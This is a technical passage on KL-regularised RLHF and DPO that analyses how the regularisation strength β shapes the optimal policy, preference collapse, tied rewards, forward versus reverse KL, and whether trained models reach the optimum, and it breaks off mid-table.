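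$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy raises the odds of preference to the power 1/β. With equal reference probabilities, the ratios are:

| Preference | Reward difference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 |
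| 70 to 30 | 0.85 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and gives typical values of β as between 0.01 and 0.1. Its example is the 80 to 20 split, which becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1.

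They argue that the damage goes beyond the representation of opinions. In one of their examples, a hard geometry problem, 60% of the preferred samples use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to a solution. The formula gives an optimal policy at β = 0.1 that favours synthetic methods by 58 to 1, so ten attempts have only a 16% chance of including at least one with coordinates. If the policy matched the 60 to 40 split, that chance would be more than 99%.

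Another of their examples is less convincing. They say the optimal policy will choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if a person hardly cares which appears. The table supports this at β = 0.01, where a 51 to 49 preference becomes a probability ratio of 55 to 1. At β = 0.1 the ratio is only 1.5 to 1, so the policy still uses both words often.

### The preference collapse argument

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call a policy "preference matching" if the probability of each response is proportional to e^r. If the preference between two responses is 70 to 30, such a policy produces them in that ratio. They apply this stricter standard only to prompts with no single correct answer, where the response depends on opinion or taste.

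The KL-only optimum is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), so in general it matches preferences only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. No real language model is uniform. Xiao and colleagues conclude that RLHF is biased even with a perfect reward model. They call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority preference, "preference collapse".

This can happen in two ways. The first is the amplification shown in the table above. Xiao and colleagues note that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a probability above 99%, and the formula shows that about 61% is enough when the reference probabilities are equal. The second is a lopsided reference policy. If the reference gives one response 99% of the pair's combined probability, the optimal policy at β = 1 carries that imbalance over, whatever people prefer. The two problems require opposite changes to β, because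 lowering it weakens the influence of the reference policy but increases the amplification.

Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum. Given these assumptions, the mathematics is sound. The result's implications for opinions depend on several further points.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence that reference policies are lopsided concerns individual strings of text. They sampled two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference policy divided its probability between them. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open language models, the split was very often close to 100 to 0, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They suspect that differences in length cause this. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by one nat on average, a response with 30 more tokens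 is about 10¹³ times less likely.

But one string can be much more likely than another without the opinion it expresses being more likely overall. Suppose a model recommends coffee half the time, always in the same short sentence, and tea the other half, in any of a vast number of long paragraphs. Each tea response is far less likely than the coffee response, even though the model recommends both drinks equally often. If people like all these responses equally, the KL-only optimum keeps the even split at every β. The preference-matching policy gives every string the same probability, so it would recommend tea almost always. A policy can therefore match preferences between strings without representing people's views in proportion.

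Like any entropy-only objective, preference matching also allows gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B on the pure preference-matching objective, the model's perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They had to change the objective to recover natural text.

The neutral value of β also depends on the scale of the reward. It is 1 only if reward differences equal true log-odds. If the reward model overfits and doubles every difference, the neutral value is 2. If developers rescale rewards to unit variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did, it depends on the original spread. Xiao and colleagues concede that β may calibrate a mis-scaled reward model, in which case its bias would be relatively minor.

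Their measurements give little evidence that a low β causes the bias. They scored each trained model by the KL divergence between its preferences within pairs and the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B with an ordinary KL penalty, the mismatch was 2.23 at β = 1, 1.98 at β = 0.5 and 1.53 at β = 0.1, so it was largest at β = 1, where the formula predicts no amplification. For OPT-1.3B it stayed between 1.16 and 1.20. Scores at different values of β are not fully comparable, because the researchers also divided the reward by β when computing them, which changes the target. Still, the pattern fits a bias inherited from the reference policy better than one created by a low β.

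Finally, some disagreement is not worth preserving. If 80% of labellers recognise the better of two answers to a factual question, few people would want the model to give the worse one 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues point out that when labellers disagree because of random error, overweighting the majority removes noise, as a majority vote does. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and the paper cites work that attributes much of this disagreement to noise. The case against amplification is strongest where people's tastes or values differ.

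### Why β cannot restrain DPO when preferences are unanimous

The reward differences above are finite, so a large enough β can always keep the resulting probability ratios small. This fails for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains the policy directly on recorded comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

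It puts the rearranged formula for the reward, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, into the Bradley–Terry formula, where log Z cancels. Let y_w be the response a labeller preferred and y_l the one they rejected. The policy then implies a predicted preference:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta h}}, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

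Here h is the difference between the pair's log-ratio under the policy and its log-ratio under the reference. DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a fraction p of labellers prefer y_w, the best value of h is log(p/(1−p))/β, as in the ratio formula. So DPO and KL-regularised RLHF have the same optimum, provided a best-fitting reward exists.

When labels unanimously favour one response over another, the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability at every regularisation strength β. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward difference. Dividing that difference by β leaves it infinite.

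Preference data are often unanimous even though true unanimity may be rare. If 80% of people prefer one response and three of them label the pair, all three will choose it 51% of the time. With a single label per pair, every pair in the dataset looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three possible responses with one comparison per pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. DPO converged on always giving A at every β they tried.

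"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" attributes β's lack of effect on DPO's optimal policy under unanimous preferences to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of being preferred as the reward. This cannot exceed 1, so β still affects the optimal policy. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, IPO's optimal policy gives the winner 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while DPO's gives it 100% at both.

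Ordinary RLHF has the same flaw in principle, because a reward model could fit unanimous labels perfectly only with infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps the differences finite and gives RLHF a safeguard that DPO lacks.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair. If the policy can adjust each response independently, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's tends to infinity in every pair, for any positive β. The preferred response need not become more likely, because the loss depends only on h. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 10⁻³, and training lowers the preferred one to 10⁻⁶ and the rejected one to 10⁻³⁰. At β = 0.1, DPO's predicted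 preference rises from 50% to 99.6%, even though the model is now a thousand times less likely to write the preferred response. The lost probability can go to responses that no labeller saw.

A real network cannot adjust each response's probability independently, because changing one also changes those of similar responses. Fisch and colleagues admit that their setting is simplistic, but argue that it is closer to practice than it seems because models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one or a few labels.

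Real training also stops early, so β does matter in practice. To predict a preference with 99% confidence, the policy must reach h = 4.6/β, which is 4.6 nats at β = 1 and 46 nats at β = 0.1. With a larger β, the loss therefore flattens while the policy is still near the reference. Fisch and colleagues note that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where training converges. This fits a small experiment in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), where DPO needed a larger β to remain stable and avoid overfitting, whereas IPO's results varied little with β.

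### Noise in the reward

The ratio formula applies to whatever reward the training run uses, including its errors. If the reward model overrates y₁ by ε₁ and y₂ by ε₂, the probability ratio of y₁ to y₂ is multiplied by exp((ε₁ − ε₂)/β). An error in the reward difference therefore changes the ratio as much as a real difference in quality of the same size.

Suppose the reward errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation of 0.14. If two responses are equally good, a difference of that size produces a probability ratio of about 4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 million to 1 at β = 0.01.

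Lowering β increases the effect of the reward model's ranking errors on the optimal policy, but not their frequency. If one response is truly better by 0.1, normally distributed errors of this size reverse the order about 24% of the time, whatever β is. When the worse response scores 0.1 higher, the optimal policy makes it 2.7 times as likely as the better one at β = 0.1, which still leaves the better response with more than a quarter of the pair's probability. At β = 0.01, the better response has almost none.

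Labelling alone can introduce errors this large. If people are evenly divided between two responses and 100 of them vote, the vote will be 55 to 45 or more lopsided about 37% of the time. A reward model that reproduced such a vote would make the optimal policy favour the chance winner by at least 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and at least 500 million to 1 at β = 0.01. Reward models average out some of this noise by pooling information across many comparisons, but pooling does not remove systematic errors, which the same exponent also magnifies.

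## When does the optimal policy collapse onto a few responses?

Whether the optimal policy collapses as β falls depends mostly on how many responses share the highest reward. If there is a single best response, its probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0. If several responses tie exactly for the highest reward, they split the probability in the same proportions as under the reference policy, which may or may not leave much variety. Near-ties behave like ties until β is about as small as the differences in reward, and as β falls further, the probability concentrates on the best response. Unless another penalty is named, the objective in this section has the usual KL penalty and no entropy bonus.

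### A single best response

Suppose every other response trails the best one by at least Δ, and the reference policy gives the best one probability p. Adding up the ratio formula over all the other responses bounds the odds against the best response:

$$\frac{1-\pi^*(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi^*(y_{\text{best}})} \;\le\; \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

As β goes to zero, so does the right-hand side, for any positive p. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies image generators, calls the limit a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability on one point.

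The bound also guarantees that the best response gets at least 99% of the probability when β is below Δ/log(99(1−p)/p). For Δ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.011 if the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time. The threshold is far lower if the best response is a long passage with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, as in the earlier example.

### Tied rewards and the filtered model

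With a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, all correct responses to a prompt tie exactly, as do all incorrect ones. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows that the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct response by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which raises the probability of a correct response from 10% to 99.96%, or from 0.1% to 95.7%.

Correct responses all have the same reward, so the reward term in the ratio formula vanishes when comparing two of them. Their probability ratio under the optimal policy equals their ratio under the reference policy at every β. Suppose the reference policy answers incorrectly 60% of the time, correctly by method A 38% of the time, and correctly by method B 2% of the time:

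| β | Incorrect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 61.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | <0.01% | 95.0% | 5.0% |

Method A is 19 times as likely as method B in every row. By β = 0.1, the optimal policy is almost identical to the *filtered model*, which is the reference policy conditioned on the response being correct:

$$\pi_f(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

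Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues proved in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) that the optimal policy converges to the filtered model as β approaches zero. Dymetman strengthened this result by proving that KL(π_f, π*) goes to zero as β approaches zero, but KL(π*, π_f) is infinite at every positive β.

The proof starts from the exact optimum. With a 0-or-1 reward, the normalising constant is Z = (1−q) + q e^(1/β), so

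$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q + (1-q)e^{-1/\beta}} \;\text{ if correct}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{(1-q) + q\,e^{1/\beta}} \;\text{ if incorrect.}$$

As β shrinks, the first expression tends to π_ref(y)/q and the second to zero, which are the filtered model's probabilities. For a correct response, dividing π_f by π* gives 1 + ((1−q)/q) e^(−1/β), whichever response it is. KL(π_f, π*) averages the logarithm of this ratio over the filtered model's responses, which are all correct, so

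$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_f, \pi^*) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1-q}{q}\,e^{-1/\beta}\right) \to 0.$$

KL(π*, π_f) averages over the optimal policy's responses instead. A few of these are incorrect, and the filtered model gives them zero probability, so their log-ratio is infinite, which makes the average infinite. This happens in the example at β = 0.1 even though the optimal policy makes an error only about once in 15,000 responses.

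An infinite divergence here means only that one distribution allows responses the other rules out. But, as Dymetman stresses, it prevents training from minimising KL(π, π_f) directly. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence is infinite for every policy it could learn.

Dymetman extends the result to any reward that reaches its maximum on at least one response, with the highest-reward responses taking the place of the correct ones. When a single response has the highest reward, only that response remains.

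The limit differs from setting β to exactly zero. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it uses many responses or repeats a single one. Any positive β breaks this tie, because the filtered model is the always-correct policy closest to the reference. The reason is that π_ref = q π_f on correct responses, so every always-correct policy π satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_f) + \log(1/q).$$

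In the example, the filtered model's divergence from the reference is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A policy that always gives one correct response with reference probability e⁻⁵⁰ has a divergence of 50 nats. At β = 0.001 this difference is worth only 0.05 units of reward, but it still determines which policy is optimal. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) assumes a vanishingly small but positive β in its analysis of training, and notes that with no penalty the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

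### Near-ties

Suppose method A now gets a bonus of 0.01, perhaps because its solutions are tidier. Without the bonus, it was 19 times as likely as method B. With the bonus, it is 21 times as likely at β = 0.1, 52 times at β = 0.01 and about 420,000 times at β = 0.001. If method B gets the bonus instead, method A is still 7 times as likely at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.001 method B is about 1,200 times as likely as method A. At β = 0.001, therefore, a bonus worth 1% of the reward for being correct determines which method is far more likely.

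Over a range of β, the optimal policy therefore makes almost no errors but still resembles the filtered model. In this example, the range runs from about 0.1 down to a little above 0.01. Lowering β further gains almost no accuracy and mainly magnifies the effect of the bonus. The range is narrower if the reference policy is rarely correct, because removing the errors then requires a lower β.

Exact ties occur mostly when a checker assigns the reward. A learned reward model returns a score with many decimal places, so two responses seldom get exactly the same reward. Adding a small term for length or formatting to a checker's verdict also breaks ties. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which aims to trace models trained on another model's judgements, deliberately shifts rewards by small amounts. It shows that each response's optimal probability changes by a factor of exp(shift/β), before normalisation.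 If one response gains 0.01 and another loses 0.01, their probability ratio changes by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 0.01.

Human preferences may break ties in a consistent direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour responses the base model finds likelier, even when the responses are equally correct. If this preference adds α log π_ref(y) to the reward, the optimal policy raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, apart from the effect of the rest of the reward. With α = 0.01, the 19 to 1 ratio becomes 361 to 1 at β = 0.01 and about 10¹⁴ to 1 at β = 0.001. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would have this effect, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

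*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. This is a fair description when one response has the highest reward or when the top rewards are nearly equal. When all correct responses have exactly the same reward, tuning β changes the error rate but not the relative probabilities of the correct responses.

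### Does the tied case count as collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues say the optimal policy often collapses onto a few responses. If correct responses have equal rewards but very different reference probabilities, they call the optimal policy unimodal "by construction", because no value of β makes a rare correct response more likely relative to a common one. Dymetman views the same optimum favourably, arguing that the filtered model, which produces only correct responses, keeps as much of the reference policy's structure as perfect accuracy allows. Kruszewski and colleagues go further and say that it preserves all the diversity of the original model.

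The two camps agree on the formula, and both would calculate 95% for method A and 5% for method B, but they compare this result with different things. GX-Chen and colleagues informally define a policy as multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability, and method B's 5% may well be too low. Dymetman compares the optimal policy with the reference policy, in which method A was already 19 times as likely as method B.

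Two simulations with 100 possible actions show how much the outcome depends on the reference policy. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) rewarded two regions equally and started from a policy that only slightly favoured one of them. GRPO covered both regions at every positive β they tried. GX-Chen and colleagues started from a policy that favoured one of two equally rewarded modes by 15 to 1, and training left that ratio unchanged. The formula predicts both results.

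Nicolicioiu and colleagues use the tied case as an example of good behaviour because self-distillation, the method they criticise, does worse. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen one correct response, and this copy tends to score similar responses more highly. The resulting optimal policy can widen the gap between a common correct response and a rare one. In their simulation, self-distillation ended up in a single region at every β.

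A language-model experiment also fits the idea that the KL penalty preserves whatever variety the reference policy has. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at β = 0.3. On the PantryPlan task, the trained model scored 0.931 for conditional diversity, close to the initial policy's 0.91. On MathIR, its diversity score was 0.099, and its chance of at least one success in eight attempts was only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that replays earlier solutions. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy's odds of a correct response are only 28 times the initial policy's, so if the initial policy rarely succeeds, the optimal policy will still often be wrong.

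A rare correct response can become up to 1/q times as likely as before, but it never becomes more likely relative to other correct responses. In the example, method B's probability rises from 2% to 5%. A method can still become more common relative to another if it succeeds more often. If the reference policy uses two methods equally often and they succeed 90% and 30% of the time, the filtered model uses them 75% and 25% of the time.

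The optimal policy is more likely than the reference to answer correctly on each attempt, so it is also more likely to succeed at least once in any number of attempts. If a trained model does worse than its starting model on this measure, it is not the exact optimum for an accurate checker.

GX-Chen and colleagues' standard is hard to apply to individual strings. For example, it would also require high probability for gibberish that can earn full reward from a checker of final answers. The standard makes more sense for distinct answers, methods or molecules, where it meets a need that Dymetman's does not. Someone looking for new drug candidates gains little from a policy that rarely produces unusual ones because the reference model rarely does. For a mathematics problem where any valid solution will do, the filtered model seems good enough.

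### Why full support does not rule out collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse by keeping the optimal policy at *full support*, meaning that every possible response has positive probability. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, with both regularisers on each. In their proof, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so the optimum has full support if the reference does. They conclude that the error-writing model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

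The mathematics is right and the policy has full support, but positive probabilities can be extremely small. In the earlier example, one response was about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A model choosing between them a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ choices and almost certainly never picked the worse one. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward actions as the coefficient approaches zero.

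Full support also doesn't distinguish a varied language model from a repetitive one. Standard models give every token a positive probability at every step, with or without a penalty, so even a model that has collapsed onto a few responses has full support.

The formula does provide a useful guarantee, but its strength depends on β. If rewards span a range R, then

$$\pi^*(y) \ge \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-R/\beta}.$$

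The error-writing model's rewards run from −1 to 1, so R = 2. At β = 2, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. At β = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is only about 10⁻⁸⁷ of the reference probability. Juneja and colleagues also give a second reason for the regularisers, that they help the two models' training converge, and these bounds don't undermine it.

### Penalising the forward KL divergence instead

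Another proposal, *forward KL* regularisation, reverses the direction of the KL penalty. It subtracts β KL(π_ref, π) from the reward, which averages over the reference policy's responses. The optimal policy would therefore incur a large penalty for giving very low probability to a response that the reference gives often, so one might expect it to stay varied.

Apart from a constant, the objective is the sum over responses of π(y)r(y) + β π_ref(y) log π(y). At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) has the same value Λ for every response. Solving for π gives the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

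$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}.$$

Λ must be greater than the highest reward, and exactly one such value makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their reference proportions, just as under the usual penalty. As β approaches zero, Λ approaches the highest reward and the optimal policy approaches the same filtered model.

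The same is true of f-divergences, a much wider class of penalties that average a convex function of π/π_ref over the reference policy. For a fixed total probability, the penalty on a set of tied responses is lowest when π/π_ref is the same for all of them. Xiao and colleagues also say that the collapse they attribute to a lopsided reference persists under any f-divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues' derivation has an exception under the forward penalty, where the optimal policy can still use a response with zero reference probability if its reward is higher than that of anything the reference would produce. The exception doesn't apply to standard language models, because they give every response a nonzero probability.

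Near-ties look much better at first. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and a reward difference of 0.1, the optimal ratios are:

| β | Usual (reverse) KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

But the forward penalty also leaves more probability on bad responses, and lowering β to correct this can leave less variety among the good responses than the usual penalty does. Suppose the reference policy gives two good responses, with rewards of 1 and 0.9, 5% of the time each, and otherwise gives responses with reward 0. At β = 0.1, the bad responses have 0.06% of the probability under the usual penalty and about 9% under the forward one. Reducing that 9% to 0.06% requires lowering β to about 0.0007, which makes the better of the good responses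 about 3,000 times as likely as the other. Under the usual penalty at β = 0.1, it is only 2.7 times as likely.

The hope that forward KL will give more variety comes from the belief that reverse KL is mode-seeking and forward KL is *mass-covering*. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse of standard methods to reverse KL, as do Kruszewski and colleagues. When GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL put the curve on one peak and forward KL stretched it over both. When they instead gave each outcome its own adjustable probability, both directions recovered both peaks. A language model is far closer to this flexible case, although it may still be unable to represent some targets.

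The contrast also concerns fitting a policy to a fixed target, not adding a penalty to a reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the reward objective with a forward KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. Switching to a forward KL penalty therefore does not turn training into mass-covering distribution matching.

Reverse KL penalises a policy for dropping a peak, but only slightly if the peak is small. If a policy omits responses that make up a share s of the target and otherwise matches it, the divergence is −log(1−s). Method B has a 5% share, so omitting it gives a divergence of 0.05 nats, which lowers the objective by about 0.0005 at β = 0.01. Forward KL to the same target would be infinite if the policy omitted method B entirely. The exact optimum therefore keeps method B, but the usual objective provides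 only a very weak training signal for keeping it.

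## Do trained language models reach the optimal policy?

When two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds under the optimal policy are the same as under the reference policy, for every positive β. Small networks trained with a moderate KL penalty match these odds almost exactly. Language models often deviate from them, usually by favouring one of the tied responses far more than the optimal policy would.

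### Small networks with a known optimum

In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds in which they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. In the main one, a hidden process generates a stream of tokens from a vocabulary of six, divided into three classes of two. A small transformer first learns to predict the stream. It then has to pick a token at certain points, and earns a reward if the token belongs to the right class. The two tokens in a class always have the same expected reward, but the pretrained transformer favours one or the other depending on the preceding tokens.

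The researchers compared the log-odds within each class before and after 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning, across many histories, and fitted a line. A slope of 1 means the trained network kept the reference's odds, and a slope of 2 means it squared them, so 3 to 1 became 9 to 1. If the slope is near 0, the network's choice no longer depended on the history.

At β = 0.04 and above, the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02 for GRPO, DPO and KL-regularised training with the exact gradient. Results were similar in other worlds and in recurrent networks, although DPO's range widened to 0.86–1.13. Li and colleagues also tested the part of the formula that depends on the reward by leaving one token per class, which removes the ties. In this case, the formula predicts that the choice's sensitivity to irrelevant features of the history should be 0.008, 0.070 and 0.154 at β = 0.04, 0.3 and 1. The trained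 networks' values were 0.009, 0.070 and 0.154.

Networks trained with a low β fall short of the optimum in another way. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio between a better and a worse response grows as 1/β without limit as β shrinks. The trained networks followed this growth down to about β = 0.1 and then levelled off, because they stopped separating the classes further once their reward stopped rising. At β = 0.001, their log-ratios between classes appeared to be roughly a hundred times smaller than the optimal ones. The extremely large ratios in the earlier tables therefore describe the optimum of the objective, and a real training run stops far short of them.

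For GRPO, the agreement on tied tokens stopped between β = 0.02 and β = 0.003. Below that threshold, and with no penalty, the networks settled on one token per class regardless of the history. Li and colleagues point out that earlier published recipes used 0.04 or 0.001, on either side of this range, and that most current ones use no penalty. The same threshold may not apply to long responses, because each decision in these worlds is a single token, whereas the KL divergence of a long response adds up over hundreds of them.

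### Two ways to drift

When β is exactly zero, every policy that always picks the class most likely to be right is optimal, so the objective does not determine which one training will find. Li and colleagues cite an argument by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that policy-gradient training without a penalty still ends at the optimal policy closest to the starting model. Li and colleagues' own runs did not end there, partly because of how the gradient works.

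Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, or logit. The gradient of the average reward raises a response's logit in proportion to its probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average. Two tied responses have the same advantage, but the likelier one gets the larger push. If d is their log-odds, p their combined probability and A their shared advantage, the push on d is

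$$p\,A\,\tanh(d/2),$$

which has the same sign as d whenever A is positive. Whatever preference the policy starts with grows.

In the earlier example, the reference policy uses method A 38% of the time, method B 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong. At the start of training, method A's logit rises 19 times as fast as method B's. If training follows this gradient in very small steps with no penalty, method A is about 220 times as likely as method B by the time the error rate has fallen to 1%. In the filtered model (the reference policy restricted to correct responses), the ratio is still 19. During training, the ratio grows more slowly as errors disappear, because the advantage of a correct response shrinks with the error rate.

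A network uses the same weights for every history, which adds a second kind of drift, because a small change in the weights can make the same token more likely in all histories at once. Nothing drives this shift at the reference policy, but the balance is unstable, and any slight asymmetry in the network grows exponentially while there is still reward to learn.

In the small transformers, the shared shift initially grew about 10,000 times as fast as the history-specific shift and came to dominate it. Under GRPO, the slope first rose to between 1.09 and 1.18, as the simple gradient predicts, then fell to about 0.4 to 0.5 as the policy collapsed onto one token for every history. All 48 unpenalised runs, over three pretrained networks and eight seeds, ended this way. Runs with the exact gradient, which has no sampling noise, collapsed even more completely. Training only the output layer produced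 no collapse within 5,000 steps, so the shift must arise in the shared layers beneath it. The dominant token was nearly always the same across seeds for a given pretrained network, but had little to do with which token that network favoured on average.

Li and colleagues then ran the same task in two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, by writing the stream as letters in the prompt. Without a penalty, the slope rose to between 10 and 20 and stayed high. They say that no run collapsed, but by collapse they mean that the network picks the same token whatever the history. For any single prompt, the result looks very much like collapse, because a slope of 15 turns a 60 to 40 preference into about 440 to 1.

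With a penalty of β = 0.3 or more, the slope overshot and came back to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04 it overshot to between 6 and 9, and in the one run the researchers continued, it came back only between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A slope of 6 turns a 60 to 40 preference into about 11 to 1, and a slope of 9 turns it into about 38 to 1. Stopping that run at step 1,000 would have left a model that looked collapsed, even though the optimal policy for its objective was still 60 to 40.

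Both systems began by amplifying each history's existing preference. They drifted away in opposite directions because the shared shift overtook this amplification in the small transformers before the reward levelled off, but never did so in Qwen3. The internal measurements fit this explanation. The small transformers quickly removed most of the component of their internal state common to all histories, while Qwen3 kept it and greatly enlarged the component that tracks the class. In two other artificial worlds, where the amplification and the shared shift started at more similar rates, the outcome varied between pretrained networks.

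This shows which drift dominated, but not why amplification happens so easily in a pretrained language model. Li and colleagues leave that question open, though they ruled out two possible explanations, the way the weights are adjusted and the length of training.

### The "1 or 2" task

GX-Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a task in which collapse is easy to see. The prompt asks the model to choose 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a fixed format. Either number earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. They trained with the ordinary KL penalty at values of β from 0.001 to 0.03, with several seeds each. In most runs, the model learned the format and earned nearly full reward. GX-Chen and colleagues report that all but one of these runs collapsed to a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured.

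The paper presents this result as an illustration of its theory, in which equal rewards never help the rarer answer. But the theory doesn't predict the result, because the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. The paper's text doesn't give that ratio, so it's hard to say how far the runs overshot it. Since the runs only "usually" settled on "1", a few settled on "2". The same optimal ratio can't be both nearly all 1s and nearly all 2s, so training must have missed the optimum in at least some of the runs.

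Why didn't the penalty pull these runs back, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments? A likely reason is that the task has only one prompt. If w is the share of "1" among the correct responses, the KL penalty pulls the log-odds back towards the reference with a strength proportional to

$$\beta\,w(1-w)\,(d - d_{\text{ref}}).$$

The factor w(1−w) is 0.25 at an even split and 0.001 when "1" has 99.9%, so the pull almost vanishes once a run has collapsed. A batch with no 2s then provides no direct evidence that they are worth keeping. Li and colleagues show that a network that sees many different histories can recover because its weights are shared across them. The penalty remains strong in histories where the reference strongly favours the losing token, and correcting the shift there corrects it in all the others. Training on a single prompt doesn't provide this correction.

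Variety fell much less when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a learned reward model. Out of ten responses to a creative prompt, an average of 4.01 were meaningfully different for the base model, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, a similar algorithm, with standard errors of about 0.25. The responses became somewhat more similar in meaning but more varied in wording. A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so at a low β the optimal policy would be far less varied than these models. They seem to have kept their variety because training stopped short of the optimum.

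### When the model cannot represent the target

A trained model can also fail to reach the optimal policy because no setting of its weights would produce it. Dymetman demonstrates this with an example small enough to calculate exactly. Responses are three tokens long, each token is 0, 1 or 2, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. Of the 27 possible responses, 9 are correct, and the base model gives a correct one about 35% of the time.

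The policy he trains is a *bigram* model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. By the time it chooses the third token, it can no longer see the first. The filtered model uses all nine correct sequences and has an entropy of about 2.0 nats, but a bigram model cannot reproduce it. Gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective, starting from the base model's entropy of about 3.1, gave these results:

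| β | λ = 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
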